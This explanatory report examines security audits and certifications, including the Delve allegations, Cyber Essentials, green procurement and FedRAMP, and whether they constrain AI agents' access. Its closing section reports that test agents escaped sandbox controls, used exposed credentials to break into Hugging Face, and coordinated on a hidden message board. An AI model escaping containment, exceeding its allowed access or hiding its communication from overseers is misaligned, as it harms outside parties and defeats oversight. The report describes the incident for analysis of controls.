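In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that sold software and services for passing security audits, of faking much of that work. DeepDelver's post, *Delve* (2026), alleged that the company produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and sent customers to firms in India that approved the reports without proper checks. It also alleged that the company skipped major requirements while telling customers they were 100% compliant.

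Most of the evidence about Delve came from a leak. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports that an openly accessible spreadsheet linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports, and that the analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports. It puts Delve's prices at $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that could include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, far less than established audit firms charge. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* adds that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, with the same typing error.

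Delve denies the allegations. It blames the similarities on standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", Infinity Compliance reported.

Templates plausibly explain some of the resemblance. Many small software companies use the same cloud services and policies, so their descriptions will look alike, and auditors reuse standard wording for their tests. The more serious allegation is that a report contained finished conclusions before anyone had tested the company's controls, which templates do not explain. If this is true, no accountant sampled 25 accounts, and the customer's report on access control was made up. The allegations remain unproven, and their author is anonymous.

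Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, quickly cut ties with it, and customers filed a class action, according to WeMoral. Inc. reported that clients including Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to competitors. A state accountancy board can revoke an audit firm's licence and an accreditation body can withdraw its approval, but neither appears to have announced such a step against the firms that signed Delve's reports.

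IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable. A supplier that gave a federal agency a false report by honest mistake did not violate the False Claims Act. But a supplier that paid $6,000 for a report, received it within days, and was never asked for its account list would have a harder time claiming that it had no reason to doubt the report.

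Commentators disagree about whether Delve was an exception. Chio (2026), who runs a company that sells a competing approach to checking suppliers, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the case exposes a wider gap between what a report describes and what happens inside a supplier. Oliver likewise argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a "checkbox exercise". Buyers share the blame. When a supplier needs a report to win a contract but nobody on the buyer's side reads it, the cheapest and fastest auditor has a strong advantage.

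### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

There is little good evidence that ISO 27001 or SOC 2 reduces breaches. Certifiers often publish encouraging figures, but these rarely include a fair comparison. HITRUST, whose security certificates are common in American healthcare, reported that 99.41% of its certified environments had no breach in 2024. The figure depends on customers reporting their own breaches, and it includes no comparison with similar organizations that lack a certificate.

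Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones is also misleading, because well-run companies find it easier to get certified. Suppose well-run companies have a 2% chance of a breach each year, badly run ones have a 10% chance, and certification has no effect at all. If 80% of certified companies are well run but only 40% of uncertified ones are, the certified group will have a breach rate of 3.6% and the uncertified group 6.8%, so certification would appear to cut breaches by almost half.

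Selection can also work the other way, since untrustworthy companies have more to gain from a certificate. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe with sites that did not, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The seal was much easier to get than an ISO 27001 certificate, so the result may not apply to ISO 27001, but a lenient audit scheme could also attract untrustworthy companies.

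A better study would compare companies that got certified only because a large customer began to demand it with similar companies whose customers did not demand certification. It would also have to account for the possibility that certified companies detect more of their breaches, which could make them look less secure. Until there is such a study of AI suppliers, the reasonable view is that a careful audit can find specific faults, such as accounts that should have been closed months ago, but its effect on the number of breaches is unknown.

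### How governments use private audits

Public buyers rely on these audits despite the thin evidence, partly because a certificate is easy to ask for in a tender. On G-Cloud, the British government's catalogue of cloud services, suppliers have stated whether they hold ISO 27001, who certified them, and what the certificate does not cover. The statement of what is not covered is especially useful for AI, because a supplier can use it to disclose that its agent product is outside the scope. Britain also has a simpler scheme, Cyber Essentials. Under EU procurement law, public buyers who ask for a particular certificate must generally accept an equivalent one.

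Since 2024, German law has required cloud services that process patients' data for doctors, hospitals and health insurers to have an attestation under C5, a government catalogue of cloud security criteria. Private auditors carry out the audits much as they do for SOC 2, but the government writes the criteria, so it could add a requirement for agent permissions without waiting for the AICPA or ISO.

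In the United States, a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report can get a cloud service into Class A, the lowest FedRAMP class. But neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate can replace the assessment that Class C requires.

In federal purchasing, a worthless SOC 2 report could do the most damage at FedRAMP Class A. A service could enter the FedRAMP Marketplace based on tests that nobody carried out, though an agency would still have to authorize it before use. Before authorizing it, an agency official can check with the state accountancy board whether the accounting firm is licensed. The official should also ask the supplier how many accounts the firm sampled and whether any belonged to an AI agent, because SOC 2 reports often omit these details.

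## Evidence of spread from Cyber Essentials and green building rules

When a government requires a certificate from its own suppliers, private buyers may start to ask for it too. This effect is hard to measure because private demand might have grown anyway. Britain's purchasing rules require Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, and Californian cities' rules require green standards in their own buildings. Cyber Essentials includes an access rule much like least privilege, but the data on it mostly cover who holds the certificate and why. A study of the Californian rules gives a better idea of what a purchasing rule can cause, though it doesn't concern computers.

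### How many businesses have Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 to protect organizations against common internet attacks. It required the certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services.

Cyber Essentials has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, malware protection, security updates and user access control. According to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), user access control means that only authorized people have accounts, and that those accounts give access only to the applications, computers and networks their holders need for their role. IASME, which runs the scheme, kept the same five controls in the April 2026 revision (*Important Update*, 2026).

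The standard certificate lasts a year and relies on a self-assessment that the company's board approves and an outside body reviews. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

The number of certificates issued each month grew from about 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of government figures, counts 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, up nearly 20% on the year before. About a third of the holders went on to Cyber Essentials Plus. The table compares those figures with awareness of the scheme in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

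| Size of business | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Certificates as a share of businesses with employees | Businesses that had heard of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 employees | 16,555 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 25% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 56% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 64% |
| **All** | **46,245** | **3.3%** | **17%** |

Including sole traders and other businesses without employees brings the share below 1%. The 3.3% figure is itself probably too high, because one company can hold several certificates and the official counts have included charities and public bodies.

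In the survey, 5% of businesses said they held the certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. Among large businesses the figure was 35%, well below the 51.6% in the table. Businesses holding more than one certificate probably explain part of that gap, and the survey covered only 155 large businesses.

The certificate has also spread while the share of businesses reporting the security measures it requires has fallen. In the survey, 24% reported controls in all five areas, down from 29% in 2020/2021. Many companies therefore have the controls without the certificate, but the growth in certificates does not show that British businesses in general have become more secure.

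### Why organizations get certified

DSIT's evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders. The most common main reason for first getting certified was a contract requirement, at 35%. Another 19% wanted to reassure customers, 17% had a customer who required it, and 16% wanted to improve their security. The evaluation's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, but respondents chose the answer "a contract requirement", which could include private contracts.

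The application form separates the two kinds of contract. These totals come from the quarterly figures that CyberSmart reproduces:

| Main reason on the application | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To give customers confidence | 10,219 (31.0%) | 18,301 (39.7%) |
| To improve security generally | 11,231 (34.1%) | 13,765 (29.8%) |
| Required for a commercial contract | 4,161 (12.6%) | 5,736 (12.4%) |
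| Required for a government contract | 4,352 (13.2%) | 5,291 (11.5%) |
| Required by a regulator | 1,134 (3.4%) | 1,347 (2.9%) |
| Required by an insurer | 638 (1.9%) | 894 (1.9%) |

Commercial contracts now account for more certificates than government contracts do, but only because the government share fell. The commercial share has barely changed in two years, so this is weak evidence that the requirement has spread to private buyers. Some commercial requirements may also come from main contractors that pass a government condition on to their subcontractors.

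The number of companies that said they wanted to give customers confidence changed the most. Such a company may have customers who expect the certificate without requiring it in a contract, or it may hope that the certificate will help it sell, but the form does not distinguish between these two cases.

These figures also include renewals, which made up 73% of certificates in the latest quarter. A company that first got certified for a government contract may give a different reason when it renews. This may partly explain why contracts appear less important in the application data than in the evaluation.

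### How private buyers use the certificate

Cyber Essentials certificate holders tend to prefer certified suppliers. In the evaluation, 15% required Cyber Essentials from their suppliers and planned to continue, and another third were considering doing so. About 61% were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23% of organizations that had never held the certificate. Holders reported saving about an hour on security checks for each certified supplier.

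Only 3% of all businesses in DSIT's survey required Cyber Essentials from their suppliers, but among large businesses the share rose from 10% to 26% in a year. Large buyers matter most to the scheme's spread because each one may have hundreds of suppliers. One large property company told interviewers that it now requires Cyber Essentials Plus from every new supplier because it wants outside testing and not just self-reporting.

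In interviews for the evaluation, some suppliers said the certificate made little difference to clients outside the public sector, who did not ask for it or sent the same long questionnaires whether or not a supplier had it. Some customers, especially overseas, wanted ISO 27001 instead. Government and industry representatives said that people did not talk much about the scheme outside public contracts.

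In 2026 the government also encouraged private demand directly, by introducing a voluntary pledge under which companies check how many of their suppliers have Cyber Essentials and take a "risk-based approach" to requiring it. The *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack* lets a company exempt suppliers if its board is satisfied with other evidence. More than 60 organizations signed at the launch, including Marks & Spencer and Vodafone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. If more private buyers now require the certificate, the pledge may be as much a cause as the 2014 purchasing rule.

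Public buyers are also still adding to demand. In *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asks all its industry partners to reach the lowest level of the ministry's own certification, which includes getting Cyber Essentials, by 31 December 2026. A jump in certificates late in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of private demand.

### What the insurance figures show

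Private buyers have more reason to ask for a certificate if it prevents attacks. The government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials does so comes from insurance claims. The evaluation cites a National Cyber Security Centre figure, based on 2022 data, that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organizations with the same policy. A government speech in October 2024, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, gave a higher figure, 92%, and presented it as proof that the scheme works.

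The comparison does not prove this, because organizations choose whether to get certified. The evaluation warns that certificate holders may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". Certificate holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organizations that had never held the certificate. They also thought they would be highly likely to have adopted the controls without the scheme.

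The earlier hypothetical example about ISO 27001 and SOC 2 assumed that badly run companies were five times as likely to have a breach as well-run ones. If every certified company were well run and every uncertified one badly run, a certificate that had no effect would still appear to cut breaches by 80%.

Real companies do not fall into such clear groups, so the controls probably explain some of the difference in claims. In a 2015 technical evaluation cited by DSIT, Such and colleagues found that the controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities attackers could exploit from the internet. But it would be a mistake to tell a company that buying the certificate will cut its risk by 92%.

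Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Smaller certified organizations can get £25,000 of insurance with their certificate, but some have larger policies elsewhere. The comparison may miss an attack if they claim on the larger policy. The government cannot check the claims figures against its own records. Narayan (2025), a technology minister, said in a parliamentary answer in December 2025 that the government held no data on whether certified organizations had reported an incident in the past year.

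In the private sector, the wealth management company St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and reports about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. Because the company imposed the requirement on its partners, selection is less of a problem than in the insurance data. But St James's Place may have made other security improvements at the same time, and the figure is self-reported.

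### Green building rules in California

The British data cannot show how many private buyers would have wanted Cyber Essentials without the government's rule, because there is no similar country without the rule to compare with Britain. California offers a better test, because some cities there adopted a purchasing rule and others did not.

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied 735 Californian cities and towns from 2001 to 2008. Some required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, a label from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. A building earns LEED points for its design and environmental performance, and architects, engineers and contractors can pass an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals. The rules did not apply to private developers, so any resulting increase in private LEED projects would be a side effect.

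The cities with green rules were larger, richer, better educated and more environmentally minded, so their developers might have built more green buildings even without the rules. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched each of these cities with others that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Prius hybrids among registered cars, which they used as a sign of green preferences. They then weighted the comparison cities so that both groups had the same mix of cities.

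Matching left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without one. The two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or votes on environmental measures, even though the researchers had not matched the cities on these. They left out the state's four largest cities and three others, including Oakland and Berkeley, because those cities had no close match.

Simcoe and Toffel then repeated the analysis for 80 cities that had no green rule but bordered a city with one, using a separate set of comparison cities.

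| Estimated effect per year | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra LEED Accredited Professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

Each percentage is a yearly effect relative to an average for the matched cities. The 30% in the first column, for example, is relative to an average of 7.4 private registrations per city over the whole period, so it is not an annual growth rate.

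The result for neighbouring cities weakens another explanation. A city that wants green buildings might also quietly favour private green projects when it issues building permits, but it has no such power over projects in the next city.

Some of the evidence is weaker. The estimate of 9.2 extra professionals is significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers normally use. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after the rule, the effects in cities with a rule were still positive but could have been due to chance. The effects in neighbouring cities were statistically significant, but professionals there were already getting accredited faster than those in the comparison cities before the rule took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about the coming rule may have encouraged them, but green building may also have been growing faster there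 for other reasons.

### Why the green rules affected private builders

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Few architects and contractors understood the LEED standard, so developers hesitated to build to it, which gave architects and contractors little reason to learn it. A city that required its own libraries and fire stations to meet the standard gave these professionals a reliable customer. Private developers could then hire them too, including developers in neighboring cities.

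The researchers tested two other explanations. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been stronger in cities whose residents already cared more about the environment, but it was not. If the rules had worked by helping existing suppliers cut their prices, the effect should have been stronger in small markets with little competition, but the researchers found no sign of this.

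Simcoe and Toffel also tested whether accredited professionals and private LEED projects each increase the other, as a deadlock would require. To separate cause from coincidence, they used green rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which should influence local developers only by increasing the number of accredited professionals in the region. More professionals led to more private LEED projects. In a separate test based on the amount of new construction, each private project led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. These results fit the deadlock explanation but, as the researchers acknowledge, do not prove it.

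The study measured how far the label spread, not whether it helped the environment. Registering a building for LEED only declares an intention to certify it, and some certified buildings may save little energy. Similarly, growth in the number of Cyber Essentials certificates does not show that fewer accounts have too much access.

### A standard that mostly stayed in government

The programming language Ada is a counterexample. In the 1970s the US Defense Department's software used hundreds of languages, which made it expensive to maintain, so the department sponsored a common one. It began to require Ada for important new systems in the 1980s, and from 1991 Congress required it for defence software where it was cost-effective.

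Defence contractors wrote a lot of software in Ada, but most commercial developers chose other languages, especially C and C++. The department dropped the general requirement in 1997. Outside defence, developers kept using Ada mainly in systems where a software fault could kill people, such as aircraft and railway signalling.

Like LEED, Ada had the government as a large customer, and the government's rule gave programmers a reason to learn the language. But early Ada tools were expensive, and C already had many trained programmers and a large stock of existing code. Most software buyers also did not care which language a program was written in. Aircraft makers, who cared about the reliability Ada was designed to provide, did adopt it.

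This history is weaker evidence than the Californian study because it has no matched comparison group. Ada might have lost to C and C++ even if the government had promoted it differently.

### What helps a purchasing rule to spread

The three cases suggest that spread depends most on whether private buyers want what the government requires. Californian developers had reasons to want LEED, because studies found that certified buildings could rent for 3% to 5% more and might use less energy. Aircraft makers had a reason to want Ada, while most software buyers did not. Cyber Essentials is in between, because some British insurers and large companies ask for it but many smaller buyers never check their suppliers' security.

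The buyer also has to recognize the label. A developer can hang a LEED plaque in a lobby, where tenants will see it. A buyer can simply ask whether a supplier has Cyber Essentials certification, but only 17% of British businesses have heard of it. Awareness is much higher among large businesses, which are the most likely to require it from suppliers.

Low cost helps certification spread, but the certificate's price is often only a small part of the total cost. LEED's registration and certification fees came to about $2,500, while the extra design and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project. Certificate holders generally considered Cyber Essentials affordable, but their most common complaint was the cost of the changes they had to make to pass. One large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that it could not comply because its machines depended on old software.

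Standards also spread more easily when suppliers serve both government and private customers and can use the same work for both. An architect who learns LEED for a city hall can use that knowledge on an office block. A company that certifies all its systems for a government contract can show the certificate to its other customers. If it certifies only the part that serves the government, the rule may not protect its private customers at all.

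Governments accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, and LEED was still becoming established when the Californian cities adopted it. Simcoe and Toffel therefore warn against expecting the same effect where the government is a small customer or the market already has mature standards.

They also point out that a purchasing rule can lock a market into the standard the government chose, even a poor one. Once hundreds of architects have trained for one label, they have to be persuaded to retrain for a better one. A government that wants private buyers to copy its rule therefore has good reason to get the content right early, because a weak requirement can spread the same way a strong one does.

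## Which AI systems and customers the requirements reach

A federal security requirement protects a hospital or bank only if the AI vendor applies it to the product the hospital or bank uses. Large AI developers often meet federal requirements in separate government editions, or through settings that only agencies have to use. Some requirements also apply to products that private customers use, but these mainly limit the vendor's own staff and servers. Private customers still decide what their agents can access.

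### One product for every buyer

A requirement spreads most directly when a vendor sells the same product to everyone. OMB tried to encourage this in M-24-15, its 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP. Under the strategic goals in FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section II. Vision*, the programme "should not incentivize or require" cloud companies to create separate products for federal use. OMB expected companies to build their FedRAMP improvements into their main services, where every customer would benefit. It also gave the GSA a year to plan how to move agencies away from government-specific cloud infrastructure, according to FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation*. Separate government products were common at the time, as JD Supra's *FedRAMP Rewritten* noted.

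FedRAMP's May 2026 draft rules repeated OMB's advice that agencies should encourage commercial cloud services "without incentivizing government-specific services". FedRAMP left that sentence out of its final rules for agencies in June. OMB's aim remains in force because each agency must still keep a policy that aligns with OMB's memo M-24-15, but an official who reads only the new rules will not find it.

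Google comes closest to what OMB wanted. In March 2025, its Gemini assistant in Workspace, the company's office suite, received FedRAMP High authorization. Google serves agencies and companies from the same infrastructure. In *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app*, Rison and Hin (2025), two Google employees promoting the product, contrasted this with vendors that run dedicated government clouds. The shared infrastructure also has an advantage for private customers. If Google restricts its engineers' access to those servers to satisfy a FedRAMP assessor, a law firm with files on them gets the same protection.

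A second example is Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's commercial product. It runs outside the company's FedRAMP environment, but a third party has attested that it meets the third revision of SP 800-171, NIST's security requirements for contractors. A federal standard therefore now covers a product that private companies also buy.

With either product, a private hospital could still give its agent an administrator's account for the patient records.

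### Government editions and agency-only settings

| Product | Relation to the commercial product | What applies only to government customers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Runs in a cloud that many customers share | A specially configured folder, a US location, and a list of features to switch off |
| ChatGPT and API for FedRAMP | Separately configured versions of the commercial products | Fewer features, a government address for API requests, and extra access restrictions |
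| Claude for Government | Same desktop application, but in an isolated environment | Separation from commercial customers, and banners that show a document's classification |

OpenAI keeps the government version of ChatGPT separate from its standard product and gives it more access restrictions and feature controls, so ordinary business customers get less of this protection. A customer cannot convert a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace to the government version, but OpenAI will move its users and their conversations to a new government workspace.

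OpenAI is narrowing the gap between the two editions, mostly by adding functions to the government one. If this continues, agencies will have an agent about as powerful as the one companies already have, with no new limits on the companies' version.

According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government*, agencies should choose the government edition if they handle sensitive data, and may choose Claude Enterprise if they use only public information or need the latest features immediately. New features may need an extra compliance review before they reach the government edition. A vendor that sold only one edition might have to make every customer wait for that review, which is a strong commercial reason to keep the two separate.

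In July 2026 Anthropic added two agents to its government offering: Claude Code, which writes code, and Claude Cowork, which works with files on an employee's computer. Both use the same application that commercial customers have. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), a department's administrators can limit the agents' permissions by setting defaults for what Claude can connect to and which features sub-agencies can use. Anthropic also limits its own access by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations by its staff.

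Anthropic published the secure settings guide it prepared for FedRAMP, so a bank could copy the settings that its own edition of the product supports. Nobody would check whether it did, however.

Agencies that buy a government edition may still have to restrict many features themselves. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists some features that lack FedRAMP High authorization but stay available until the agency turns them off. Agencies cannot turn off certain others, so Google recommends training staff not to use them. Training is a much weaker limit than a technical block, especially when an agent can choose its own tools.

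An authorized feature can also give an agent more access than it needs. The features authorized at FedRAMP High include a tool for building agents without writing code, and connectors to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. An agency could connect all three to an agent that needs only the calendar. In September, the Defense Department was still reviewing these features for its own use.

A few private organizations can buy the government edition. Google Cloud offers Gemini for Government to research institutions and government contractors as well as to federal, state, local and tribal governments. A university laboratory with no federal contract might get the same settings as an agency, but an ordinary retailer would not.

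### Contractors, and vendors that refuse the terms

Flow-down terms like those in the GSA's clause can also extend a requirement to companies further down the supply chain. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) advised contractors to find out whether their AI vendors would accept those terms.

These terms protect only government data, wherever it goes. A developer that agrees to keep its engineers away from an agency's claims records can still let them read a private insurer's records if its contract with the insurer permits it. Extending the terms to subcontractors therefore binds more companies but may not protect more customers.

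The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a federal buyer's decision can affect private companies, although the decision was a ban rather than a security requirement. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

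The courts have narrowed these measures. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations as unlawful retaliation. The judge also blocked Hegseth's order to contractors and the government-wide ban on Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

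The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had told customers that their use for any other purpose was unaffected. An aircraft parts maker could therefore use Claude for its civilian orders but not for its defence contracts. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

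A vendor can also keep a federal requirement out of its products by refusing it. For example, a company that did not want to list every tool its agent can call could decline a contract that required the list. Unlike Anthropic, it would probably lose only that contract.

The appeals court's reasoning may also affect limits on agents. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. A supplier that built fixed limits into a military agent might face the same objection. The Pentagon would have less reason to object to limits it could set and remove itself.

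### State programmes, private reviews and insurers

States can extend a federal requirement by accepting FedRAMP's assessments as their own. Texas certifies the cloud services its agencies use through a programme called TX-RAMP. Under the Texas Administrative Code, the state's technology department "shall accept" a FedRAMP authorization once it has evidence of one. It must do the same for StateRAMP, a programme for state and local governments now called GovRAMP. GovRAMP describes its programme as modelled on FedRAMP and built on NIST's standards.

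OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached TX-RAMP Level 2, but for different kinds of product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the certification for its two FedRAMP editions, so Texas's requirement does not extend to the version that companies buy. Anthropic's certification covers Claude for Enterprise and its developer platform, according to Carahsoft's *Texas Risk, Authorization Management Program Certification (TX-RAMP)*. Private companies use both products, so in this case Texas's requirement applies to products that government and private customers share. Anthropic's certification runs from April 2026 to April 2029.

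Private customers' security requirements may also influence government certification. Texas has a faster route for services that already have a private audit, and Texas DIR's *DIR TX-RAMP Fast Track Assessment* accepts evidence including SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. A vendor that qualifies this way may be showing the state work it did for private customers rather than to meet a federal requirement.

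Private buyers can ask for similar evidence in their security reviews. Large companies commonly send suppliers a security questionnaire before signing a contract. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lets customers start a security review, find answers to common questions and request its SOC 2 report. OpenAI also has a Level 1 listing, which is based on self-assessment, in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry.

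Most of this evidence comes from private audit schemes. Anthropic's attestation against SP 800-171 is a better example of federal influence, because a customer can request the attestation letter under a confidentiality agreement, and a bank could then ask its other AI suppliers for the same thing. But the letter covers only Anthropic's service, so a bank that wants to know which tools an agent can call and who can add more has to ask in its own questionnaire.

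An insurer could refuse to cover an agent whose owner has not restricted its access. AIUC, which insures agents, is the closest AI example, but it wrote its own requirements rather than taking them from a federal purchasing rule. Insurers would spread a federal rule only if they copied it into their own conditions, for instance by asking applicants whether they meet AC-6, NIST's least-privilege control.

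### How much the government's business is worth

Whether vendors accept a requirement for all their products depends partly on how much they need the government's money. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though actual payments could be much lower.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The next table compares those figures with the Pentagon contract, first as if the department had spent the full $200 million in one quarter, then as if it had spent it evenly over two years.

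| Assumed payment | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million in one quarter | 14% | 1.2% |
| $25 million a quarter for two years | 1.8% | 0.15% |

At its 2026 rate, Anthropic earned $200 million, the value of the contract, in about 26 hours. The contract would matter even less to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, already had revenue of more than $100 billion a quarter in 2025.

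The GSA's deals for civilian agencies bring in even less revenue. Anthropic offered Claude for Government at $1 per agency, for any number of users, until August 2026. OpenAI charges agencies no platform or seat fee and discounts eligible usage by half.

These contracts do not include everything the government spends on AI, because agencies also buy models through resellers and larger cloud services. But total spending would have to be far higher to give the government much financial power over Anthropic. Federal customers would have to spend about $3.4 billion a year, or 17 times the total ceiling of the Pentagon contract, to make up 5% of the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

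The vendors may be offering the discounts because they hope agencies will come to depend on their products and pay more later. They may also value the government as a reference customer, because a bank may trust a product more if it knows a federal agency uses it.

This second kind of value is harder to measure. According to Defense News, Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation. Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. The company made that claim while fighting the designation in court, where it had good reason to stress its losses. Some of the losses also came from orders that stopped agencies and contractors from using Claude, rather than from other customers losing confidence.

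Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that the company gave investors a similar warning, though companies routinely include such warnings in a prospectus. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion after the designation, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. This shows that a leading developer could survive the government's disapproval, but not that the disapproval was harmless, since Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute.

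A large developer will probably accept a moderate federal requirement if it can confine the cost to a government edition, but it has much less reason to change a commercial product that earns hundreds of times as much. Blacklisting a company puts more pressure on it, but an agency could hardly use that to settle a disagreement about which tools an AI agent can use.

The government has more power over smaller companies. For a software firm with annual revenue of $40 million, a $4 million federal order equals a tenth of that revenue. Such a firm may also be the right target for requirements on agent permissions, because it often builds an agent on a large developer's model and decides which files and tools the agent can use. If the firm builds separate permissions for each tool to win the order, it may find it cheaper to include them for all its customers than to maintain two versions.

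### Products and users outside the requirements

Some AI systems stay outside these requirements even if every vendor sells one shared product. The most widely used of these systems are consumer products. OpenAI's July 2026 compliance list names eight products for businesses, schools and developers that its SOC 2 or ISO security audits cover, and none of them is the ordinary consumer version of ChatGPT. People who connect a personal assistant to a mailbox containing medical letters have no purchasing department to ask how the vendor limits access.

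Business customers who build their own agents face the same gap as federal agencies that do. An online shop could build a refund agent on OpenAI's API and let it delete orders and change bank details, and OpenAI's SOC 2 report would still be accurate. Unlike an agency, the shop may not have its own security assessment that requires least privilege.

The vendor has almost no role when customers use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Google offers more than 200 models through its Model Garden, including open-source ones and models from other companies. It keeps its own servers within the federal authorizations, but customers have to secure their own deployments of other companies' models, and Google does not check whether those deployments comply. If a private clinic downloads an open model and runs it on an office computer, it does not get the protection of Google's servers either.

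A federal agency that uses an open model can still restrict the account in which the model runs, and a contract can require a supplier to do the same. A clinic has to decide on such limits itself. It may have good reasons to use an open model, such as keeping patient records off other companies' servers, but that choice may eliminate vendor access while leaving the agent's permissions unlimited.

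### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

AI developers also run agents inside their own companies, where no customer sees them. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had placed them in isolated environments with certain safeguards switched off to measure their hacking skills. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, attributes roughly 5% of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

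On 8 July agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day, and announced the incident on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

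OpenAI intended to give the agents very little access. The agents exploited a flaw in a service inside the test environment that was supposed to let them obtain approved software packages without reaching the wider internet. A rule that only required OpenAI to write down narrow permissions would not have prevented the break-in. The company also needed barriers the agents could not get through and monitoring that would have caught them sooner.

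The independent evaluator METR investigated the agents' behaviour in August. Two of its staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and the investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they found the answers to their test.

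METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigation did not audit OpenAI's access controls or examine earlier incidents in training or the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI hired other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings of its own report.

OpenAI held several certificates and reports at the time, and their scopes explain why they gave no warning:

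| Approval | What it covered | Did it cover the test agents? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Listed customer products, from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | No internal research system was on the product list |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Security management for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | Apparently not |
| FedRAMP certification | The two government editions | No |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Management of OpenAI's consumer and business AI products and models | Perhaps in part, but the standard has no rule limiting an agent's tools |

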